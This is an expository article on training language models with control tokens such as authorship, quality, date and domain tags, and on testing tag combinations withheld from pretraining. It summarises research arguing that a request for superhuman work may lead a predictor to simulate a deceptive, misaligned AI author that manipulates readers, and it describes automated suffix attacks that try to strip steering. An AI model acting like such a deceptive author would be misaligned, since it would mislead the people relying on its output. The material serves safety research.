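# Testing control tokens on tag combinations withheld from pretraining

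## Authorship tags and the combination that training never shows

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a document, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it can write the rest by drawing from those probabilities repeatedly. Developers build such a model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in an enormous corpus of books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as an extremely good predictive model of that corpus. Developers later turn the same model into a chat assistant by training it further on dialogues.

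A predictor is a language model viewed as estimating which text would follow the text so far. It continues a weak student essay with more weak writing, because that is how weak essays continue. To get good work from a predictor, a user has to supply an opening that good work is likely to follow.

Developers can make that easier by labelling the corpus. A tag, or control token, is a token or short header attached to training text that states a property of the text, such as its year, its web domain, its quality grade, or whether a human or an AI system wrote it. The model learns what kind of text goes with each tag, and a user can later supply the tag to request that kind of text. When documents carry several tags, each document has one combination of values, such as human author and high quality. Each combination is called a cell, and the cells that occur in the training data make up the support.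 A user can also supply a combination outside the support. How a model responds to one has to be tested, and researchers have a particular reason to care about the result.

### Why a request for superb work points to an AI author

The reason comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a long analysis of how people might safely use a very capable predictor. It compares the process that turns the world into training data to a camera, which is the predictor's only contact with the world. Things happen, people write about them, some of the writing reaches the internet, and a developer scrapes and filters it. Given a piece of text, the model in effect infers which states of the world would most probably have put that text in front of the camera, then uses them to predict what the camera would pick up next. The paper offers this as a conceptual picture and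 does not claim that the network literally contains such machinery.

A user can therefore condition the model only on observations. A prompt can contain a headline that reports a discovery, but not the discovery itself, so the model fills in whatever else must be true for the headline to exist.

A language model infers, among other things, who wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues ask the reader to imagine conditioning on an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely source was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a chess program. The best guess about the player therefore depends on the year, even if the moves are identical.

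Bayes' rule shows what drives the flip. Write "superb" for the observation that a text reaches some very high standard. Then:

P(AI | superb) / P(human | superb) = [P(superb | AI) / P(superb | human)] × [P(AI) / P(human)]

The last factor is the ratio of AI to human text overall, and the one before it compares how often each kind of author reaches the standard. Suppose AI systems write 1% of all documents, and one AI document in a hundred is superb, compared with one human document in a million. The odds that a superb document has an AI author are then about 100 to 1, even though humans write 99% of all documents. Hubinger and colleagues expect the problem to grow because more AI text will enter training corpora, which raises the last factor, and because AI systems will get better at the work, which raises the other. If the standard rises until no human meets it, P(superb | human) goes to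 zero and the odds have no upper limit.

An AI author need not be a bad thing, as with a chess game written by a chess engine. The argument needs a second step, from an AI author to a misaligned one, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose the prompt requests a full solution to the problem of aligning AI, dated one year from now. Humans are very unlikely to find such a solution in a year. It is also improbable that a deceptive AI would publish something that looks like a solution in order to manipulate its readers, but a good predictor may assign this second possibility a higher probability. This can happen even if the corpus contains no writing by a malign superintelligence, as long as the model gives some probability to one existing. The predictor need not be superintelligent either. If a human researcher tried their best to write what a malign superintelligence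 would write, one should not follow the resulting advice, and the same is true of a human-level model.

This second step is the weaker of the two. How likely an AI author is to be misaligned depends on what the model has learned about AI systems, and Hubinger and colleagues grant that if the predicted AIs are probably aligned, their output should be fine. They object that this makes the method useless as a safeguard, since it works only in worlds that would have been safe anyway.

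### Do models infer the author at all?

All of this assumes that a model's predictions depend on some estimate of who is writing, and the evidence for that in 2023 was thin. Hubinger and colleagues had one suggestive sample from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. It wrote a bland article on the future of AI that ended with a line crediting "an AI writer". When they put the question of authorship at the top, before any of the article's text, the model gave the name Sophia. This would be expected if the model had updated its estimate of the author from its own prose. However, they note that its further training might have biased it towards describing itself as an AI, and that a byline at the end of an article may itself be typical of AI text.

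There is now much better evidence that models can tell whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and a plain prompt, with no tools or reference texts, and asked who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. Across some 36,000 documents, the best general-purpose models matched Pangram, a commercial detector. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, got both judgments right for 27% of documents, compared with 91% for Claude Fable 5.2.

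But a model can let authorship shape its predictions without being able to answer questions about authorship, and the reverse is also possible. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after the training that makes them assistants. Simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal activations separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. The texts were German and some were very short (chat messages cut to 25 words, where the documents in the other study averaged 751), so the poor answers do not contradict the strong ones from frontier models. The results do show that a model can carry information about authorship without using it to answer a question.

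The worry about AI authors depends on whether information about authorship affects the model's continuation. A wrong answer to "did an AI write this?" does not rule that out.

### From dates and web addresses to authors

Hubinger and colleagues discuss labeling the training text as one remedy. Their immediate concern was whether a predictor could show what researchers will write in 2050. They suspected that current models, given a future date, would write what somebody today would write while pretending to be in the future. When they asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often accepted an excerpt dated before 2022 and rejected the same excerpt with a later date. They drew only a weak conclusion because the results were inconsistent. The model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100, and it accepted snow in New York in July.

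One proposal is to tag every text in the corpus with its date and URL. A user could then condition on the metadata itself, such as a particular website and a date five years in the future, instead of only writing a prompt that claims that date. A parody on another website would no longer fit the request. The tag is still an observation that someone could have faked or got wrong, so the proposal's proponents want developers to commit to using genuine metadata throughout training.

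The metadata should sit at random points in the text, with date and URL in random order. This detail, credited to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, is important for later experiments because a model trained on such text learns to predict the tags as well as to follow them. Anyone can then stop the model partway through a document, insert the marker that opens a metadata block, and read off the probabilities it gives to each date or website. This tag readout uses the format of the model's pretraining, so it does not depend on how the model answers questions in conversation.

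Hubinger and colleagues end with a list of open problems, several of which concern these tags. They ask how supplying a tag changes the behaviour of a model trained with metadata, and whether the tags the model predicts can reveal what it is predicting. They also ask whether conditioning on reliable sources makes the model more accurate, and how reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, changes the tags it predicts. Finally, if developers can find and tag the model outputs in a pretraining corpus, they ask whether the tag can be used to detect when a model is predicting another model.

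That last question already contains the authorship tag. An authorship tag specifies the author directly, while a date only indirectly affects who the author is likely to be. A text marked 1990 is unlikely to be by an AI, but a user who relies on that date gives up everything people have learned since. The tag is also an alternative to a more drastic proposal in the same analysis, which is to remove all AI text from the corpus in the hope that the model learns never to predict any. With the tag, AI text can stay in the corpus under its own label, and users can ask for human text.

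One difficulty with an authorship tag is that "a human wrote this" has become vague. Desai and colleagues need four categories, because either the ideas or the prose may come from a model. Some of the texts in their category for human ideas in AI prose are human documents in which a model changed about 2% of the words. A tag with only two values forces a choice about how to label these mixed cases. The choice matters because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a malign AI could get humans to write what it wants, and a tag based on who wrote the prose would label that text human even though the ideas came from an AI.

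The other difficulty is that what a model learns from labels on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments, all on news texts, to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages they became inverted, making them worse than uninformed guesses. Fine-tuning on questions and answers is very different from tagging a whole pretraining corpus, so this result doesn't justify predicting the same failure there.

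### The grid

Suppose, then, that a developer attaches two tags to every document, one for the author and one for quality, and that quality has three values. "Beyond any human" means better than anything a human has written. There are six cells:

| | Ordinary quality | High quality | Beyond any human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human author** | documents exist | documents exist | no documents |
| **AI author** | documents exist | documents exist | documents exist in some fields, such as chess |

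Users would most want the top-right cell, which represents a request for superhuman work from a human author, whose intentions people understand. More data collection cannot fill this cell. It is empty by definition, because any better work by a human would raise the standard for what counts as superhuman.

Without an authorship tag, a request for the right-hand column leads to the bottom row, by the arithmetic above. The human tag is meant to keep the model in the top row. But the training data included no examples from the top-right cell, and at least two kinds of output would fit the data. The model might take whatever separates high from ordinary human work a step further. Or it might produce what AI systems write at that level of quality, with the human tag affecting little more than the surface.

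Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about the most advanced capabilities in this cell. They think careful conditioning can reach what some conceivable human or group of humans could do, which exceeds anything humans have done so far. But they call capabilities beyond any conceivable human society "essentially impossible to get safely just via conditioning predictive models", because asking for them all but guarantees that the model predicts an AI. They were considering conditioning in general and had no model trained with authorship tags to try it on.

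Nobody can check the model's output for the top right cell directly, because there are no real documents to compare it with. The cell next to it can be tested, because plenty of high-quality human writing exists. An experimenter can keep all of that writing out of the training data while leaving in ordinary human writing and AI writing of both grades. The model then faces a smaller version of the original problem, in which it is asked for human writing at a quality level where every document it has seen is by an AI. The experimenter can compare the output with the withheld documents to see whether it resembles them or resembles high-quality AI text with a human label. How much success on this cell would indicate about the top right one remains an open question.

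## How reward tokens and metadata headers are trained

In their analysis, Hubinger and colleagues only proposed pretraining on tagged text, or conditional pretraining. Other groups have trained models this way, mostly to make output less toxic or training more efficient. None of the models described here has a tag for human or AI authorship, but they show how developers attach tags and what a model learns from them.

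### A good or bad token before every sentence

The method dates back at least to CTRL, a 2019 language model whose developers put control codes, such as the source domain, in front of its training documents. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) based the codes on a score instead of a source. They wanted a model that learns from bad text without imitating it, because deleting web documents that contain insults, private data or sloppy code also removes whatever else the model would have learned from them.

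They cut every document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. A reward model, meaning a program that scores text by how well it fits people's preferences, gives each segment a number. If the number reaches a threshold, a "good" token goes in front of the segment, and otherwise a "bad" token does. The model then trains on the whole sequence. For a document with segments x₁ to xₙ and control tokens c₁ to cₙ, training maximises:

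log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

This splits into two terms for each segment:

log P(cᵢ | everything earlier) + log P(xᵢ | cᵢ, everything earlier)

The first term trains the model to predict the token from the text so far, which means predicting whether the next sentence will be good or bad. The second trains it to write text that matches the token. To get good text, a user starts the sequence with the good token and samples from there.

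Each model had 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Each of the three tasks had its own scorer. The toxicity scorer was Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The privacy scorer counted items such as email addresses and phone numbers, and the Python scorer counted violations of a style guide. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional pretraining.

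They also tried discarding low-scoring documents, along with three methods that change how much each segment counts in training. Only conditional training gave one of the best trade-offs between cleaner output and general capability, measured by closeness to GPT-3, on all three tasks, although discarding documents did produce tidier code. A model that had ordinary pretraining and was trained on the reward tokens only during fine-tuning stayed considerably more toxic than one pretrained with them, even after 1.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning.

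Detoxify both labelled the training text and graded the output, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning quirks of Detoxify's scoring. A more basic limit is that the experiment doesn't test unseen tag combinations, because the model has only one tag with two values and the corpus has plenty of text under each.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project, by Maini and colleagues in 2025, that combined harmfulness tags with filtering, rephrased text and examples of refusals. Other researchers changed the method by tagging whole documents instead of sentences, replacing the score with facts about where the document came from, and no longer training the model to predict the tag.

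### Hiding the header from the loss, and removing it at the end

Metadata conditioning is conditional pretraining in which the tag describes the document's origin. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used the web domain, which needs no extra labeling because most web corpora already record it. Their method, MeCo, begins each document with its domain on one line, followed by a blank line and the text.

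Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is normally the model's surprise at every token in the sequence. Gao and colleagues count only the document's own tokens:

loss = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | header, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Loss masking excludes the header tokens from the training loss but keeps them in the context, where they can influence every prediction. This removes the first of the two terms in the objective of Korbak and colleagues. The loss was masked because training on the header tokens slightly lowered benchmark scores in preliminary trials. As a result, the model gets no direct practice at estimating the tag, and a withheld-combination test has to allow for this if it relies on tag readouts.

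Models trained only on documents with headers do badly without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without headers, compared with 55.7 for ordinary pretraining. Gao and colleagues therefore use plain documents for the last 10% of training. This cooldown continues with the same optimiser state and learning-rate schedule, and it raises the average to 56.7. Mixing in 10% plain documents throughout training gives 56.4, so most of the benefit comes from including plain text, not from putting it at the end.

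The MeCo model trained on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion, a data saving of 33%. MeCo also improved benchmark scores at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and on three different web corpora. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but they argue that the variance between runs should be low.

Perplexity is less publicized than the test scores, but it matters more to anyone who regards the model as a predictor. It measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It was 13.2 for the ordinary model, 12.9 for the ordinary model with extra data, and 13.3 for MeCo. The headers improved the model's answers to test questions but not its predictions of untagged text.

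### Where a tag gets its meaning

The tags still work after the cooldown, even though the last tenth of training omits them. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable domain for each benchmark, such as a site called factquizmaster for science questions, and put it in front of the test items, without tuning the names by trial and error. This raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7 to 57.2, and the ordinary model's only from 55.7 to 55.8.

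Half a point is a small effect, but the effect is larger when the prompt contains no worked examples. On a test of common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 60.9 under the domain of a trivia site and 53.6 under that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, but both sites are real. The paper's introduction reports a gain of about six points from the invented factquizmaster, while the detailed results show a gain of that size for the real trivia site. The half-point average is therefore more reliable evidence on invented names.

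Even so, it suggests that the model infers the tag's meaning from its spelling. The tag names a site that does not exist, so the model cannot have learned the meaning from training documents labeled with it. But "fact" and "quiz" occur in other domain names and in ordinary prose, and the model has learned what sort of text surrounds them.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with its own random string, so that pages from one site still shared a header but the header no longer resembled any word. The benchmark average was again 56.7. Headers that gave only the last part of the domain, such as "org", did worse at 56.2, and short topic labels written by another model reached 56.6. Gao and colleagues conclude that the header helps training mainly by grouping related documents, and that its text does not need to be meaningful.

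The invented domain names and the random strings suggest that a model can either learn a tag's meaning from the documents that carry it or infer it from the tag's wording. Neither experiment isolates learning from tagged documents. The model can learn what a random string means only from those documents, but Gao and colleagues report only benchmark averages for the random strings and no attempt to steer with one. The invented domain names do steer the model, but through their wording; an invented random string would presumably have no effect.

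A model may respond sensibly to the header "human author, high quality" because it can read English, even if it has never seen those two tags together. This ability would be useful, but it would not show that the model had learned the effect of each tag and combined them.

A benchmark gain also cannot show that a model has learned what its headers mean, because a header without content can produce part of the same gain. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) put the same five new tokens in front of 90% of their training sequences, so the tokens carried no information about any document. The model still averaged 47.1 over nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for ordinary pretraining and 47.7 with full web addresses as headers. Attention from the documents to the five tokens varied with document quality, so the model had apparently used the tokens to store its own estimate of quality.

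### Inferring a tag that nobody supplies

Users often omit the tag when they prompt a model that was trained with tags, so the model has to estimate which tag would have applied. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that training with tags can make a model worse at this.

The experiments used artificial text because nobody knows the full set of facts behind a real web page. The text was generated by context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that each replace one symbol with a short string of others. Generation starts from a single root symbol. At each of five levels, rules replace every symbol with two or three symbols of the next level, and the symbols at the bottom are the text. Each level has two alternative rule sets, and a coin flip decides which one applies to a given sequence. Five flips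 give 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars, and the metadata records the result of each flip.

The models had 12 layers and differed only in how many of the five flips the header included: none, one, three or all five. Half of the training sequences carried this header, and the other half had blank tokens in its place to keep the length the same. Only the text counted toward the loss.

With the header supplied at test time, the tagged models predicted the text much better. Without it, their average loss was practically the same as that of the model trained with no metadata, which fits the flat perplexity of MeCo. The differences appeared when Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the start of a sequence and checked whether it could finish it grammatically:

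| Flips shown in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models that had seen three or five flips performed very poorly on the shortest prompts but recovered on longer ones. On those longer prompts, the models with one or three flips did slightly better than the untagged model, but the five-flip model never clearly did. Similarly, after five tokens, classifiers fitted to the internal activations of the three- and five-flip models identified the grammar no better than chance, but by 50 or 100 tokens most of the gap had closed.

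Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction in two:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ over tags of P(continuation | prompt, tag) × P(tag | prompt)

A header makes the first factor easier to learn because the model can practise on one grammar at a time. But the model then has less need to infer the grammar itself, so it learns the second factor less well. This does no harm when the prompt is long enough to make the grammar obvious, but it hurts performance on short prompts.

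This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the tagged models estimated the grammar less accurately early in a sequence, they should also have predicted the early tokens less accurately, but they did not. After five tokens, the loss was 0.8867 with no metadata and 0.8866 with all of it. When the model writes whole sequences from a short start, something must be going wrong that average loss does not measure.

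For a user who supplies the tags, the first factor is what counts, and there the result is encouraging. The second factor is what a tag readout measures. With a header in front of the text and a masked loss, the model never learns to output that estimate, although an experimenter can still compute one by scoring the same text under each tag:

P(tag | text) ∝ P(text | tag) × P(tag)

where P(tag) comes from the tag's frequency in the corpus. Fan and colleagues show a more direct way. They placed the metadata after the document and kept it in the loss, so that the model had to read the text and then name, for example, its quality score. A model trained like this on two-digit scores predicted them very accurately when they opened a metadata block and let it continue. The exercise did not improve its benchmark scores, and they suspect that it spent too much effort on the scores. Coarser grades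 of 3, 4 or 5 did help when placed after the text, as did detailed topic labels, and these models needed about 20% fewer tokens to match ordinary pretraining.

### Two headers at once

In the work described so far, each document had one kind of tag, but Fan and colleagues also trained a model with two. All their models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on educational web pages, with the metadata left out 10% of the time. When the header was the page's full web address, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained without metadata on 100 billion. A two-digit quality score had the same effect. The model with both headers learned faster only at first, and by the end it performed about as well as the one without metadata.

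Fan and colleagues call this the absence of an additive effect. The result concerns training speed and doesn't show whether tags can be combined. For models trained with headers in front of the text, they ran the benchmarks with an empty header, so the models never received an address or a score at test time. Testing whether two tags compose would require supplying both and examining the generated text.

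The two questions can have different answers. If a model composes its tags perfectly but the second tag adds little information to the first, training will be no faster, yet the model will still respond correctly to any pair. Something like this is probably the case here. A full web address nearly always points to one page with one quality score, so the model hardly ever sees the same address with two different scores and has little opportunity to learn what changing the score does while the address stays fixed. In the grid of authors and qualities, by contrast, each author value occurs with several quality values.

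Training speed and control are also separate for single tags, since a coarse tag can be useless for speeding up training and still be a strong control. Fan and colleagues found no benefit from quality scores rounded to three grades, with a benchmark average of 46.6 against 46.7 for ordinary pretraining. Korbak and colleagues used only two grades, for a different kind of quality, and their token cut toxicity nearly thirteenfold.

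In another test, they trained small classifiers on the models' activations to identify which of 13 journalists had written each of about 2,000 Guardian articles. In the middle layers, the models trained with web addresses or detailed topic labels did best, and the ordinary model did worst. None of the headers named the author, but training with them seems to have helped the models represent writing style more clearly. This is slightly encouraging, but all 13 journalists were human, so the test doesn't show whether headers also help a model distinguish human from AI prose.

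### Hundreds of features in a separate channel

Castillo and colleagues use many more than two tags. Their models take a set of features that describe the next stretch of text, chosen from a vocabulary of 844 for Mancelle-3B and 2,074 for Mancelle-400M. The researchers start from the same split as Higuchi and colleagues, but they worry about who controls P(tag | prompt). If the model has to infer from the context whether it is writing Wikipedia or Reddit, a few Reddit-like sentences can tip it into Reddit, so whoever writes the context controls the choice. Supplying the tag from outside the context prevents this, provided the model relies on the tag.

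The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at each token. Castillo and colleagues ran each segment of about 256 tokens through Google's Gemma 3 and recorded which features became active. They used a language model to remove unreliable features and clustering to merge near-duplicates. For each segment, they revealed a random number of features, from 1 to 48 that were present and up to 48 that were absent. They left out the rest, so the model was trained on partial descriptions of varying length.

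A separate encoder reads these features, which are not placed in the text as a header. The part of the model that writes text can read the encoder's output but cannot change it. To make the model rely on the features, Castillo and colleagues also cut the documents at 15% of segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations. At these cuts, the features are a much better guide to what follows than the earlier text is. In a comparison at the smaller scale, this splicing made the model 12% more steerable at full strength.

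The training objective has a second part:

loss = text loss + 0.1 × feature-prediction loss

The second term trains the model to predict, from the text so far, which features the next segment will have. Korbak and colleagues had a simpler version of this prediction, which MeCo dropped. When nobody is steering, the model feeds its predicted features to its own encoder and writes the next segment accordingly. To steer, a user blends in the features of a chosen concept, which at full strength replace the predicted ones.

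A language model scored how clearly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Over 100 concepts kept out of training, Mancelle-3B averaged 1.31 at full strength. Two stronger models of similar size averaged 1.19 and 1.21 when simply prompted to express the concept, and the differences are within the noise. Mancelle's advantage is that it better resists attempts to suppress the concept. Castillo and colleagues used an automated attacker to search for a suffix that would remove the concept from the replies. After eight proposals per concept, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its score, while the two prompted models kept 26% and 19%.

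The comparison is closer with a model that was trained on steering. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, on their own steered conversations with the concept in the prompt. It then scored 1.61, and under the suffix attack it still scored 1.41 to Mancelle's 1.23. Pythia held up less well against other attacks. A second attacker, trained with reinforcement learning to write suffixes, broke the steering for 21 of the 47 concepts that Pythia could be steered towards, compared with 2 of 37 for Mancelle. Under an attack that optimises the input numerically, Pythia scored 0.56 and Mancelle 1.06. An attacker who can write into a model's internal activations weakens steering about as much in Mancelle as in the other models.

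Mancelle-400M provides the clearest evidence that the training method is responsible, because Castillo and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model of almost the same size trained on the same data. After the attacks on the input, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model never scored above 0.83. This advantage came with lower general ability. On a combined benchmark where guessing scores zero, Mancelle-400M scored 0.15 and the ordinary model 0.22.

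New combinations are unavoidable, because there are more than 10²⁶ ways to choose 12 of the 844 features and the larger training corpus has only about 420 million segment boundaries. Most of the larger sets that a user might supply never occurred in training as exact sets, and the model evidently handles them. But a new set of 12 may consist entirely of pairs that occurred together many times in training, which makes it a much easier case than a human tag combined with a quality level that appeared only on AI text. The evaluations steer towards one concept at a time and do not separately test features that never occurred together.

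The test pairs concepts with unrelated questions. When Mancelle-3B was asked why Kobe beef is so expensive and steered towards loans and mortgages, it compared the price to the balance on a high-interest corporate loan. However, the model had already been trained to connect unrelated concepts and questions. Its fine-tuning data included about 361,000 conversations in which another model had answered a question through a randomly assigned concept. The test therefore used new concepts in a task the model had been trained on.

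Castillo and colleagues have an interface that turns a sentence into features. When they used it for a composed request that described the absence of a concept in words, the model moved towards the concept instead. Reversing the numerical signal for the concept worked much better. The channel can therefore represent absence, and the fault seems to lie in the translation from language to features.

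They also prove what their text loss rewards. Let C be the context, F the features supplied and Y the next segment. The expected loss per segment is:

H(Y | C, F) + average over (C, F) of KL( true distribution of Y given C, F ‖ model's distribution )

The first term is the unpredictability that remains once context and features are known, and no model can reduce it. The second is the distance between the model's distribution and the true one, which is zero only when the two match exactly. The loss is averaged over the pairs of context and features that occur in training. A pair that never occurs adds nothing to the loss, so two models can both reach the lowest possible loss and still respond to that pair in completely different ways.

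## Different ways a tag combination can be missing

A pair of tags can be missing from the training data for different reasons, and the reason determines whether the experimenter can compare the model's output with a correct answer.

| Case | Documents in training | Documents elsewhere | Can anyone score the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cell | a few | yes | yes |
| Withheld cell | none | yes | yes |
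| Empty cell | none | none | no |
| Tag value never seen in any cell | none with that value | depends on the value | only if documents exist |

If a corpus of a billion documents includes only two hundred high-quality texts by AI systems, that tag combination is a rare cell. Training pushes the model only weakly towards the right distribution for it, because the loss weights each cell by its frequency, so even large errors there barely raise the overall loss. An experimenter can set some of the two hundred texts aside and score the model on them.

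The experimenter withholds a cell by setting aside every document in it. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) give the example of images that show a waterbird or a landbird against water or land, with no waterbirds on land in the training data. They distinguish this from the more commonly studied problem, in which all four groups occur but some are much rarer than others. They also assume that each pair of attributes produces the same distribution of images in training and at test, so a withheld cell has a correct answer. Under further assumptions, they prove that the combinations seen in training fully determine some of the missing ones.

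A combination can also be absent by accident. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, studied CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. They searched standard test sets for combinations of objects that never occurred together in a model's training corpus. In tests of finding the image for a caption, 17% to 44% of items had such a combination, and the share generally fell as the corpus grew. Because the test sets contain real examples of these combinations, they can be scored in the same way as a withheld cell.

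Wiedemer and colleagues also required each combination to be plausible. They call this hard to verify in general, but their test items were real photographs, so they met the condition automatically. An empty cell has no real items to test on. People can still judge whether they like the model's output, but they can't compare it with real documents that have those tags.

In the last case, a single tag value is missing from pretraining. *Learning Graph Embeddings for Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2021) distinguishes a model that has seen every object and every state, but not every pairing, from one that meets new objects. If a corpus grades documents from 1 to 5, a request for grade 6 belongs to the second type. The model's response will depend heavily on how the tag is written. The number 6 comes after 5, and the invented web domains of Gao and colleagues worked because of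 their spelling, but a new, untrained token gives the model no information about what it means.

### AI authors in 1950, human authors in 2040

Many documents have an AI author or the date 1950, but none will ever have both, because no AI system was writing documents in 1950. It is hard to say what a good response to a request for this combination would be. A modern model's imitation of a 1950 newspaper has an AI author but a modern date, while a 1950 magazine story narrated by a robot has a human author. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar request, in which a user conditions on a nuclear war in 2020 and the model has data showing that there was none. The model might describe an alternative past, but it might also treat the text as fiction or infer that a deceptive AI had manipulated the past.

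In a real corpus, the combination "AI author, 1950" might not be missing, because some web pages carry wrong dates. If forty AI-written pages are misdated to 1950, the combination is rare instead, and every example of it is an error. The model then learns that "AI author, 1950" means a modern page with a wrong date, which is correct for those pages and reduces the training loss.

A human author with the date 2040 is a different case, because the model has never seen the date tag 2040 with any author. Documents from 2040 will exist one day, and until then researchers can create the same situation by ending the training data at an earlier date.

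Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913, so its predictions can be checked against anything written since. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines running up to 2025 and measured how badly the model predicted a description of each event together with its year. Models with historical cutoffs predicted events after their cutoff worse than earlier ones, while the performance of the modern Llama-3.1-8B changed comparatively little across event years. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists other model families with fixed cutoffs, including one with a checkpoint for every year from 1999 to 2024.

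An experimenter could combine a cutoff with date tags by tagging every document with its year, ending the corpus at 1913, requesting text from 1925, and scoring the model on real documents from that year. Telling a modern model to ignore later events would not be a substitute. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding that models recall economic data from their training period even when users tell them to respect an earlier cutoff date.

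Even a perfect archive of 1925 would be an imperfect test of a model's forecasts, because it records only one of the ways the year could have gone. If a model gave a particular war a 30% chance and the war happened, the forecast may have been good, yet every newspaper printed during the war would count against it. A thousand documents from the same year depend on many of the same events, so they provide much less evidence about the quality of the forecast than their number suggests.

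### Better than every human document

The request for a human author with quality beyond any human document seems similar to the request for 2040, since both go past the end of a scale. But documents dated 2040 will exist once that year arrives, while humans may never write a document of that quality.

Whether the cell can ever have a correct answer depends on how the developer defines the grade. If the grade means "better than everything humans have written so far", the cell is empty at every date. If the grade means a fixed score that no human document had reached when the developer labelled the corpus, a human might reach that score ten years later, and the cell would then have a correct answer. Some scores may be beyond what any human could achieve, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

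With a fixed score, the historical method works for part of the range. An experimenter could ask a model trained on text up to 1913 for better physics than anyone had written by then, and compare its output with what physicists wrote later. This would test whether the model can exceed the quality of past human work, but not whether it can exceed what any human could write, because humans wrote the later physics.

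The way a tag combination is missing can also vary by field. In chess, AI systems have produced games at the superhuman grade, so the model has seen that grade, but never with a human author. In a field where neither humans nor AI systems have reached the grade, the model has seen no examples of it in that field. A single quality tag for all fields hides this difference, and the model would have to infer from chess what "beyond any human" means for, say, a legal brief.

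### Text by a human with AI help

Suppose a biologist writes a paper and a model rewrites half of it. A developer whose authorship tag has only two values can label the paper human or AI, drop it, or add a third value for mixed authorship.

These choices can change the result of a withheld-cell experiment. Suppose the experimenter withholds high-quality human writing. If mixed texts count as human, the experimenter removes the good ones too. If they count as AI, they stay, and the model trains on much excellent human reasoning and phrasing under the AI label. This makes the second model's task easier, even though the withheld cell is empty in both experiments. Dropping all mixed texts avoids this problem, but then the corpus lacks a common kind of document and the tag grid doesn't show the gap.

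A third value makes the request for a human author clearer, because it now means a human without AI help, but the superhuman cell is still empty. People working with AI systems may produce documents better than any that people wrote alone, and these would fall in the mixed row. Whether such documents would satisfy a request for human work depends on why the user wanted a human author, so more data cannot settle the question.

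### Leakage

Leakage is information about a withheld cell that reaches the model without the cell's tags. The byline of a famous novelist can identify a document as human even if it has no authorship tag. A mediocre AI-written review can quote three paragraphs from an excellent human novel. If a developer ends training with untagged documents, as Gao and colleagues did, and does not apply the same filter to them, the model trains on the withheld writing itself. Even a filter that catches 99.9% of 50 million documents lets 50,000 through.

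In the CLIP study, a combination can have a count of zero even though the model saw it in training. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present only if the caption named it and an image-recognition program found it. A photograph of a dog and a piano captioned "my dog" therefore does not count as a pairing of the two.

Models trained on historical text can also learn information from after their cutoff. Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 wrote "Digitized by Google", and that another with a 1930 cutoff correctly named the US president in 1936. They removed the ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donor notes that modern libraries had added to old books, as well as editors' credits from a collection of court proceedings. Information can also enter after pretraining, because example answers written by a modern chatbot contain modern vocabulary.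 Luo and colleagues therefore accepted only answers composed of words from an old source passage and a short list of function words.

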